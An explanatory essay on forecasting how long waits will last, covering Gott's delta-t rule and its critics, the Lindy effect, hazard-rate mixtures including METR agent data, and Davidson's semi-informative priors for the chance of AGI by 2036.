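Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In December 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and had the list notarised. He then offered Gott a separate bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old. Caves would win $1,000 if the dog died before reaching twice its current age, and Gott would win $2,000 if it did not. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so his expected gain from the six bets was $3,000, with only an 11% chance of a net loss.

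Gott refused, telling Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), "I don't do bets." He said that the bet was biased and that the rule worked for a dog picked at random from the list. He later expected the 95% limits to hold for at least 22 of the 24 dogs, and was unsure only about two puppies. He wrote that the rule should not apply to only the youngest or only the oldest dogs, because those are special by definition. In 2008 Caves checked with the owners and found that all six old dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

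Gott's defence fits the bottom row of the table, where the rule is right about a group chosen without regard to age. But his published forecasts were about individual things whose ages he knew, and learning a dog's age does not make the dog special. Someone forecasting when a research problem will be solved always knows roughly how long people have been working on it, so she is in the same position as someone betting on a 12-year-old dog.

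### Which quantity is uniform?

Goodman (1994), in *Future prospects discussed*, objected that Gott's premise relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sober explains that someone who knows nothing about a number of years also knows nothing about its square or its square root, but assigning equal probabilities to the values of one of these quantities makes the probabilities for the others unequal. Gott answered that some versions of the principle are valid and that his is one of them.

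Gott's forecasts for humanity depend heavily on the unit he counts in. Counting in years, he gets an upper limit of 7.8 million more years. He has also used births, of which there have been about 70 billion so far, and the limit is then 39 times that, or 2.7 trillion more. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, notes that at the current birth rate that many births would take only about 19,000 years.

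A research problem raises the same difficulty. Suppose the number of people working on the 70-year-old problem has doubled every ten years. If the present is a random point in calendar time, there are even odds that the wait will last at least another 70 years. If it is a random point in the total amount of work, there are even odds that the problem will be solved by the time the work done so far has doubled, which takes about ten years if the growth continues. The delta-t argument gives no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

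The rule can even contradict itself when a forecaster applies it to everything. Weatherson (2007) makes this objection in *Against the Copernicans* by considering two things of different ages. Suppose that one problem has been open for 70 years and an unrelated one for 20. The rule gives the newer problem a 50% chance of staying open for another 20 years. But "both problems are open" has also been true for 20 years, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of staying true for another 20. The two probabilities can be equal only if the older problem is certain to stay open whenever the newer one does, which is absurd. A forecaster therefore has to decide which things the rule applies to, and she can't do so from their ages alone.

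### Looking at real lifetimes

Sober argues that the relation between a thing's age and its future is an empirical matter that nobody can work out in advance, and that when there are no data, "you should go out and get some." Older people have fewer years left than younger people. For some groups of organisms, data assembled by the biologist Van Valen suggest that a genus or family is equally likely to go extinct however long it has existed. Gott's rule requires a third pattern, in which older things have longer futures, and requires it in an exact form. For example, the Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, so the rule implied a one in forty chance that it would last more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that anywhere near one in forty repressive regimes of that age last that long.

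Olum looked up the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990 and compared them with Gott's 1/D prior, which would put equal numbers of shows in every tenfold range. The running times did not fit the prior, as they peaked at around 50 to 100 days and then fell sharply. Beyond the peak, the number of shows with a running time of D fell roughly as 1/D^1.7, which is quite close to the 1/D² that Gott's rule needs. The rule did well for long-running shows because their lifetimes happened to have nearly the right distribution.

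Gott's rule did much worse for new shows. If a show has been open for four days, the rule gives it a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156 days. In Olum's data, 78% of such shows closed in that time. Few of the 44 shows in Gott's test were that new, so the test was unlikely to reveal this error.

Olum also shows that the 1/D prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs. To make its probabilities add up to 100%, Gott suggested cutting it off at 10^5,000,000 years. The prior then spreads its weight evenly over about five million tenfold ranges. On the day the Berlin Wall went up, it would have given the Wall about a one in a million chance of lasting between 1 and 100,000 years. Nobody believed that, and a forecaster who starts from a more reasonable prior will generally not arrive at Gott's rule.

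### The defence from ignorance

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), a detailed defence of Gott, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. She finds two erupting, and the stopwatches beside them show that one has been going for minutes and the other for years. She would not be surprised if the first stopped while she watched, but she would be amazed if the second did. It seems natural for her to expect the older eruption to continue for longer.

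They argue that a visitor who is this ignorant should make the same forecast, in numbers, whether the stopwatch counts minutes or years. By Jaynes's argument about scale, only the 1/D prior has this property. They answer Caves and Olum much as Gott does, by saying that the visitor's prior can be about geysers that are erupting now. Such a prior already allows for the greater chance of meeting a long-lasting one.

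The example is good evidence that age can matter, but not for Gott's particular numbers. Like the passenger who didn't know how often the buses came, anyone unsure of the time scale will expect the older geyser to keep erupting for longer. The visitor would be just as amazed under a prior with half a virtual success, which gives each geyser a 71% chance of lasting as long again as it already has, compared with 50% under Gott's rule.

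Monton and Kierland defend a weaker claim than Gott's. They say that people often, and perhaps always, know more about a thing than its age, and should then start from a different prior. Almost no marriage ends within a minute, so a one-minute-old marriage does not have an even chance of ending in the next minute. But it is still reasonable to expect a couple married for years to stay together longer than a couple married for two weeks. Monton and Kierland call this a "Gott-like shift" and accept that for some things, such as adult humans, the shift goes the other way.

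Monton had earlier criticized Gott's argument, claiming with Roush in 2001 that some versions of it conflict with Bayesian updating and that it refutes itself. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's online record, saying that he now thought Gott mostly right "in the absence of other information". His paper with Kierland addresses one worry about updating by showing that the rule is consistent over time. A forecaster who applies it after ten minutes and then updates on ten more gets the same answer as one who first applies it after twenty. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) quoted Monton supporting Gott's call for colonies on other planets, again on the condition that other evidence is absent.

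That condition is hard to meet. *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (John Q, 2007), an economist's reply to Gott's supporters, argues that anyone interested enough to ask about something almost certainly knows something relevant. For example, space agencies have missions scheduled for years ahead, which makes a very early end to human spaceflight less likely than the rule implies. When there is hardly any data, even a little prior information changes the forecast a lot, so the forecaster gains more by thinking about the problem than by applying a formula to the age of the thing in question.

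### How the question comes to be asked

Gott excludes cases in which the observer is there because of the thing's age. He would not use the rule at a wedding, since the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland explain the exclusion with a tour bus that takes visitors to watch a geyser start. Suppose the visitors know that all geysers erupt either for an hour or for many years, but not which. After a few minutes the bus leaves, with the geyser still erupting. The visitors have learned nothing about which kind it is, because they would have seen the same few minutes in either case. If the bus had merely happened to pass a geyser that was a few minutes old, its age would have been evidence for the shorter time. People who have followed a research effort from its launch are in the same position as the tour's visitors, so they should only rescale.

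People also tend to ask about long waits. Glanz asked about the White Sox because he was a fan who had endured a long drought, and nobody would have asked about a club that had won the year before. Similarly, a list of famous open problems contains none that mathematicians solved quickly. The present is therefore not a random moment in such waits. This invalidates the delta-t argument but doesn't affect a forecaster with a prior over total durations, because she already takes the wait's full age into account. She does need to adjust if people are asking because of something connected with the end of the wait, such as a recent breakthrough that makes a solution look close.

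The rule is exactly right for a thing of unknown age found at a random moment, but in that case it doesn't help set a date. For a thing of known age, it is a defensible starting point when the forecaster can't name any relevant time scale, and Caves agrees with Monton and Kierland on this. Such a forecaster could begin with a 12.5% chance that the 70-year wait ends within the next ten years. She should drop that figure as soon as she learns how long similar problems took or how the work is going.

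Gott recommends the same when better data exist, and his forecasts for Bill Clinton's presidency show how much they help. In May 1993 Clinton had been in office for 127 days, so the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton stayed in office for 2,795 more days.

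## Why long survival can predict longer survival

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left. A book in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers at Lindy's Deli. An arrival-time forecast concerns how long a wait will last, so the effect means that a problem open for 100 years probably has a longer wait ahead than one open for ten. Gott's critics showed that the length of a wait so far can't establish this without a prior, but Ord shows that many reasonable priors produce it.

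### Broad and narrow forms

Broadly, the effect means only that expected remaining life grows with age, which happens whenever the hazard rate keeps falling. More narrowly, it means that remaining life equals age. By remaining life, Mandelbrot meant the mean, while other authors mean the median, which is the further time that a thing has an even chance of surviving.

Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, worked out what each narrow form requires. If either holds at every age, lifetimes must follow a power law, in which the survival function falls as a power of time: S(t) = (m/t)^a, where m is the shortest possible lifetime and the exponent a sets how fast survival falls. The chance that something of age T lasts a further time x is then (T/(T + x))^a, which gives

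mean remaining life = T/(a − 1), if a is greater than 1

median remaining life = T × (2^(1/a) − 1).

The mean remaining life equals the time already survived, T, only if the exponent a is 2, and the median equals T only if a is 1. If a book has been in print for 40 years and the exponent is 2, its mean remaining life is 40 years, but it has an even chance of going out of print within 17 years, because a few very durable books pull up the mean. With an exponent of 1, its median remaining life is 40 years and its mean remaining life is infinite. The chance that it stays in print for another 360 years is 1% with an exponent of 2 and 10% with an exponent of 1.

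Predictions can differ greatly depending on whether the mean or the median remaining life is assumed to equal age. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) estimated how long a detected signal from alien technology would last. They considered signals lasting between one year and a billion years, from emitters that appear at a steady rate. If mean remaining life equals age, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. If median remaining life equals age, their formula gives a limit of about 350 million years for the same probability.

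Only the median form is much use for a first event, because any chance that the event will never happen makes the mean wait infinite. The median wait is finite as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of that is less than half.

### Constant hazards of unknown size

A natural explanation for the effect is that things grow tougher as they survive shocks, which the essayist Nassim Taleb calls antifragility. Ord shows that nothing has to grow tougher. Suppose that an item has a constant hazard rate k, and that an observer who doesn't know k treats every value from 0 to K as equally likely. If she knew k, her survival function would be the memoryless curve e^(−kt). Since she doesn't, she averages the curves for all the possible rates:

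S(t) = (1/K) ∫ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), where the integral runs from 0 to K.

Once t is several times 1/K, the term e^(−Kt) is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), a power law with an exponent of 1. The chance that a wait of length T continues for a further time t is S(T + t)/S(T), or about T/(T + t). This equals one half when t = T, so the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far.

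For example, a forecaster may know that an event's rate is constant but not what it is, and treat all rates from 0 to 1 event a year as equally likely. She starts with a 90% probability that the rate is above 0.1, or one event every ten years on average, and estimates the hazard at 0.5 a year. After ten years without the event, she gives rates above 0.1 only a 37% probability and estimates the hazard at 0.1 a year. After 50 years, the figures are below 1% and 0.02 a year. Her estimates fall because long waits are less likely at higher rates. At a rate of 1 a year, a wait of at least ten years would happen only about once in 22,000 cases.

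The same arithmetic applies to a population of items with different constant rates. Items with high rates tend to fail early, so those that survive a long time mostly have low rates. In Ord's example, an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope that has survived for a long time probably has longer left than a newly made one, though no single isotope shows this effect. A distribution formed by averaging others in this way is called a mixture.

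Conversely, *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that if the median remaining life rises in a straight line with age, the lifetimes must have the same distribution as a mixture of constant hazards whose rates follow a gamma distribution, a curve that is either bell-like or steadily falling. This covers the corrected version of Laplace's rule that adds w years to the record, because its median further wait is T + w. A forecaster whose median further wait lengthens steadily as time passes is therefore forecasting exactly as if she believed the hazard rate was constant but unknown, even if she has no opinion about hazard rates.

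Long survival can predict longer survival even when the hazard is rising. Ord considers a hazard that grows as a power of time and whose overall size is unknown. If it grows in proportion to time, the survival function falls as 1/t², so the median further wait is always about 41% of the wait so far. Suppose that a research field adds the same number of people every year, and that the chance of success in a year is proportional to the number of people working that year. Each year then offers a better chance than the last. But a forecaster who doesn't know how hard the problem is learns from each failure that it is probably harder than she thought, and this outweighs the growth in effort.

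### Where the effect fails

The effect depends on the observer giving some probability to very low rates. If she is certain that the rate is above some minimum, a long enough wait brings her estimate close to that minimum, and further waiting then barely changes her forecast. Such a minimum means she is sure that the event is possible and that it isn't very difficult. Someone who is certain that the yearly rate is at least 2% will always think the event at least as likely as not to happen within the next 35 years, even after waiting for centuries. It is hard to see what could justify that certainty for a new technology or an unproved conjecture.

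Ord also finds that the effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. The human death rate grows this way in later life, which may be why a 90-year-old doesn't have longer left than a 60-year-old. The same happens with a first event if the yearly chance of success is proportional to something that doubles at regular intervals, such as the number of researchers. After a long wait, the further time needed for an even chance of success settles at one doubling time.

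The table compares these cases for an observer who starts with a uniform prior over the size of the hazard and has already waited long enough to rule out the highest values.

| What the forecaster believes about the hazard | Even-odds further wait after 20 years | After 40 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, size unknown | 20 years | 40 years | 200 years |
| Grows in proportion to time, size unknown | 8 years | 17 years | 83 years |
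| Constant, size unknown but at least 2% a year | 12 years | 17 years | 28 years |
| Doubles every ten years, size unknown | 8 years | 10 years | 10 years |

In every row except the third, the even-odds date is when the total opportunity since the start will have doubled. If every year offers the same opportunity, that takes as long as the wait so far. If yearly opportunity grows exponentially, it soon takes only about one doubling time of that growth. This helps with a question Gott's argument left open, whether to measure the 70-year wait for a proof in years or in work done. Each unit should have the same chance of success, and forecasters can look for evidence about which units do. If a proof comes from researchers' efforts, and each researcher-year has about the same chance of producing it, forecasters should count researcher-years.

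### Three routes to the same formula

Laplace's rule, Gott's argument and Ord's averaging all lead to the same chance that a wait of length T continues for a further time t:

1/(1 + t/T).

Laplace assumed a uniform prior over the chance of success in each trial, and Sevilla and Erdil made the trials ever shorter. Gott assumed that the present is a random moment in the wait. In his Bayesian version, he instead used a prior over total durations. Ord assumed a constant rate, with a uniform prior over that rate.

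When trials are short, Laplace's route is close to Ord's, because treating every chance of success per trial as equally likely is almost the same as treating every rate up to about one event per trial as equally likely. Making the trials shorter therefore raises Ord's upper limit K, and the formula becomes exact at every T only when K is infinite. With a finite K, it is a good approximation only after a wait several times longer than 1/K. A finite K is an advantage early on because it limits the initial hazard. The continuous version of Laplace's rule gave a newly launched interstellar programme an even chance of arriving within a day, whereas a forecaster who caps the rate at one arrival per century starts with a hazard of only 0.5% a year.

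Gott's argument doesn't require a hazard rate. It works equally well if each wait has a fixed length that nobody knows. A forecaster who thinks the date of a discovery is already settled will therefore make the same forecasts from elapsed time as one who thinks every year brings a fresh chance, as long as both use the same survival function.

All three routes lead to a power law with an exponent of 1, but their agreement doesn't show that this exponent is right. They all assume that the event will happen eventually and use no information about how long such events usually take. In the rate versions, the exponent equals the number of virtual successes, so the prior that amounts to half a virtual success gives an exponent of one half.

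Ord describes a mechanism proposed by Taleb that gives this smaller exponent without a prior over rates. An item's health drifts up and down at random, and the item fails when its health first falls below a threshold. Once an item has survived a long time, its median remaining life is three times its age. A forecaster could apply this to an event that happens when a randomly drifting quantity, such as a price, first crosses a given level.

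### What people expect from the time elapsed

Real durations don't all follow one rule, and people's guesses reflect this. Griffiths and Tenenbaum divided 350 undergraduates into groups of 208 and 142 and asked each student about five kinds of everyday quantity. For each kind, the student saw one of five possible starting values and predicted the total. A student might be told, for example, that a cake had been in the oven for 35 minutes or that a caller had been on hold for 3 minutes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the predictions with real records, including the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems.

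The students made the predictions that a bell curve requires for film running times, as they had for lifespans, and those that a power law requires for poem lengths, as they had for film takings. They also predicted cake baking times well, although these follow no simple curve. If they had used Gott's prior for everything, they would have doubled every starting value.

People's predictions for the caller on hold showed a Lindy effect: the longer the caller had already waited, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be. Under the best-fitting power law, the total wait is about a third longer than the wait so far, so a caller who has waited 3 minutes would expect about one more, and a caller who has waited 23 would expect about eight more. Researchers disagree about how real waiting times are distributed, so this result shows what people believe about queues but not whether they are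 right.

The students overestimated how long pharaohs would reign. The best prediction adds about 6.5 years to the reign so far, however long it has been. The students correctly added a roughly constant amount, but it was too large. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies adding about 12. The students may have been thinking of modern monarchs without allowing enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians. People forecasting an unprecedented event risk the same mistake, because they have to borrow a time scale from more familiar cases. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, on the same kinds of question and found its beliefs about pharaohs more accurate than people's.

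Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked students about the length of marriages but had to drop the question, because 52% answered "forever", which left no median number of years to analyse.

Since each student answered only once per topic, the good results could have come from averaging across a crowd. The psychologists Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) reproduced them with a model in which each person remembers only two cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the starting value. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested this explanation by asking the same people repeatedly and drawing each new starting value at random between zero and the person's last answer. Someone who remembered only two cases would soon give the smaller one every time, while someone who knew the whole distribution would give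 answers that spread out to match it. The answers contradicted the two-case model and supported the idea that individuals know a good deal about how everyday quantities vary.

People gain that knowledge over a lifetime of seeing films, poems and phone queues end. They have no such experience of waiting for the first AGI, so the experiment gives no reason to trust their intuitions about when AGI will arrive.

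### A falling hazard or a mixture

Even a large set of completed cases can't show why the hazard appears to fall. Recent research on AI agents illustrates this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a skilled person would need for it. Some researchers read this as a survival curve, with task length in place of time and the agent's failure in place of death. Ord had suggested that an agent's chance of failing is the same for every minute of human work, but he changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. The curve's shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. It was below 1 for every AI model, and typically about 0.6.

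*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't support the conclusion. Each task appears in the data at only one length, so the curve combines changes in the hazard as an agent works through a task with differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhao constructs three hypothetical worlds, one where the hazard within each task falls, one where it stays constant and one where it rises. All three produce exactly the same curve when the differences in difficulty between tasks are chosen to fit.

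Running the same task twice can distinguish Zhao's three worlds, provided that the two runs are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. For tasks of the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance that both runs succeed is 33% if the hazard falls, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises. A rising hazard can produce the same overall curve only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and then an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again.

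Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data, of about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. He found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, the results for the five most capable models pointed to a rising hazard. The newer set gave similar results, but they disappeared when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which the data can't confirm. And an apparently rising hazard might mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle that.

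Suppose that, in a large collection of conjectures, the longer a conjecture has been open, the less likely mathematicians are to settle it in the next year. Perhaps each conjecture becomes harder to settle as people use up the promising ideas. Or perhaps each has its own constant chance of being settled in any year, and the easy ones are settled early. Nobody can rerun the search for a proof from the same starting point to see which explanation is right. But if a forecaster knows only a conjecture's age, both explanations lead to the same forecast, because both give the same survival function.

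The explanations imply different things about possible remedies. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, warn that policies based on a pattern in a whole population can fail when their success depends on how individuals respond. A new method could bring the hazard back to its early level if mathematicians have used up the promising ideas. But if the conjecture was always hard, the hazard was never high, and a new method would have to work better than any of the old ones.

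## Semi-informative priors for AGI

Someone forecasting a first event has to decide roughly how long it should take and how many virtual successes to assume, and can't learn either from the length of the wait. Davidson (2021) makes both choices for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

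Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop usually taken as the start of AI research. Once a year she learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. She hears nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability she should give to AGI by 2036. He calls her answer a semi-informative prior because it draws on general knowledge about research but not on the state of the technology.

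### Laplace's rule applied to AGI

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same prior gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. Nobody who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have accepted those odds in 1956. Jeffreys's prior is little better, giving 82% for the first ten years. As with the earthquakes, shorter trials would make the early odds even higher.

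A long enough record of failure would correct this early optimism, but 64 years is short for a project that might reasonably take centuries. Under this prior, the chance of AGI arriving next year is low only because of the failures so far. A sensible forecaster would also have had reasons for doubt before the first failure, so her probability of AGI by 2036 should be below 20%.

### Four inputs and a formula

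Davidson treats Laplace's rule as one of a family of rules, each defined by four inputs. The start date is when the forecaster begins to count failures. The trial definition sets what counts as one opportunity for success, such as a calendar year. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success on later trials.

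Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. The imagined record then contains vN trials, of which v succeeded. After n real failures, it contains vN + n trials and still only v successes, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is v/(vN + n), or

1/(N + n/v).

Here N measures how hard the task looked at the start, and n/v is the difficulty that the failures have added. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. The prior over the chance of success p is a beta distribution with density proportional to p^(v−1)(1 − p)^(v(N−1)−1).

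With one virtual success, the chance that the next t trials all fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + t). This is the corrected version of Laplace's rule that adds w years to the record, with w = N − 1. A forecaster who set the first-trial probability at 1/300 (N = 300) would therefore have given even odds, in 1956, of AGI within 299 years.

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking what size of update seems reasonable. The table shows how far failures would lower a yearly chance that starts at 1/100. The last two columns give the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, for two first-trial probabilities.

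| Virtual successes | Yearly chance after 50 failures (from 1/100) | After 100 failures | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/100 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% |

He finds the drop to 1/600 far too large, since 50 failures in a row are unsurprising if the yearly chance is 1/100. The drop to 1/110 seems too small to him, because 100 failures in a row have only about a 37% chance if the yearly chance is 1/100. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, a range he chose by intuition. If the first-trial probability is low, the choice within that range makes little difference over 16 years, but it matters more over longer periods. Starting from 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 33% with one virtual success and 23% with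 half of one.

The start date also matters less if early years count for less than modern ones. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began, gives 0.22%, but this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered as good a chance of AGI as 1990 did. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the forecast is about 3%.

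### What six more years change

Davidson's central case for calendar years uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in 2021 is 1/364. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%.

If no system built by the end of 2026 meets his definition of AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance for the next year will be 1/370. The chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 will then be 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%.

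Almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having ten years left instead of 16. At the end of 2020, the rule gave a 2.7% chance of AGI in the following ten years, and at the end of 2026 it gives 2.6%. The forecaster has learned very little from those six years because in 2020 she already gave a 98% chance that they would pass without AGI. If AGI still doesn't arrive, her estimate of its yearly chance won't fall to half its 2020 level until 2384.

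| First-trial probability | Even odds, at the start, of AGI within | Yearly chance at end of 2020 | At end of 2026 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1/66 | 1/72 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 1/114 | 1/120 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/164 | 1/170 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/364 | 1/370 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
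| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1/1,064 | 1/1,070 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Even Laplace's rule, which responds most to each failure of the rules in the table, lowers the yearly chance by only about 8% after six more years without AGI. Anyone whose forecast for AGI has changed sharply since 2020 must therefore be relying on something other than the passing of time, such as progress in what AI systems can do.

The table also shows that the lack of AGI since 1956 is a better reason to reject high forecasts than to adopt very low ones. In 2020, even a forecaster who had begun with Laplace's even odds for the first year could give AGI no more than a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But decades of failed attempts can't by themselves justify a chance well below 5%. Davidson concludes that anyone who goes that low must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

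### Setting the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, and there is little evidence about its value. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. That median would suggest about 1/76, but the list leaves out fields that failed. His conservative estimate is a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives 1/300, and his optimistic estimate is 50% within 50 years, which gives about 1/50. He treats 1/3,000 as a floor because it implies only a 3% chance of success in a century of sustained effort.

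Two other classes set upper limits on the first-trial probability. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that would transform society, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If all ten had the same first-trial probability, it would be below 1/100. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the work, similarly argued that the prior should apply equally to mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. The other limit comes from how rarely a new technology has transformed work and society. If that has happened twice, and faster technological progress makes it more likely, the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1/130.

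The class of notable mathematical conjectures gives a value of about 1/170. It has the best data of the four classes, but he considers it the least relevant because solving a conjecture is so unlike building AGI. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon, but he didn't work out what values they would give.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. That range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Better data on how long comparable projects took could therefore change the forecast far more than another decade without AGI.

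### Counting researchers

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for trials, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson rejects the obvious alternative, counting each researcher-year as a trial, because in a field that grows exponentially it squeezes most of the probability into about 20 years. Also, after 1,000 years of failure by an ever-growing field, a forecaster who counted this way would still be as hopeful about the following year as before, like the forecaster whose hazard doubled every ten years.

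He instead counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial, and he justifies this with an economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years so far. The model says that technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. Studies of 20th-century research suggest that φ is below 1. Dividing by A^φ and integrating over time then gives A = kR^m, where k is a constant and m is 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and the increase is about 2%.

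Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in researcher-years does too. His forecast depends heavily on this assumption, which he defends by saying that the effort needed for AGI is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and that the number of impressive breakthroughs per 1% of progress doesn't seem to rise.

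If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson treats 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research effort from 1930 to 2014, as typical. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as it would with calendar years. Judging by the number of papers, AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so each year counts as about two and a half typical ones. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 failures and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 further trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about double the figure for calendar years.

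The forecast depends on the growth rate assumed for the comparison fields. If they grew at 8.6% a year, AI's growth is less exceptional and the forecast is only 5.1%.

### Counting computing power

The last kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop any AI system. To convert between research and computing, Davidson makes a rough estimate from OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, over a period in which total researcher-years would have roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing.

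Davidson starts the count at the amount of computing one dollar bought in 1956 and takes it up to GPT-3, whose training in 2020 cost about $4.6 million. He assumes that computing will become 100 times cheaper by 2036. He puts the chance of AGI by then at 7% if the most expensive training run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

Davidson also tries priors based on biology. One gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years, about 10^24 operations. Another sets that point at the computing done by animal nervous systems over all of evolution, about 10^41 operations. With these included, his central figure for computing rises to 15%. Part of the rise comes from the evolution-based prior, which starts counting failures only when a training run reaches 10^21 operations. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that many, so there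 were few failures to lower the estimate.

These assumptions date from 2021, and the lower spending figure soon looked too low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Even if that sum covered more than the computing for the final run, spending seems to have reached the level of the lower-spending case more than a decade early. Davidson had called that case conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018.

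Faster growth in computing means more failed trials by 2026 and more trials to come. Suppose that the largest training run by the end of 2026 used 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-3. With the exchange rate above and a first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years, each tenfold increase counts as about 11 typical years of research, so the six years since 2020 count as about 33 failures. These failures lower the chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI only from 2.2% to 2.0%. The forecast for 2036 depends much more on how many further tenfold increases developers can afford by then.

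### The final range

The table gives Davidson's estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036. The last column combines a high first-trial probability with either a start date of 2000 or the late start described above for computing.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
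| 1% more computing in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

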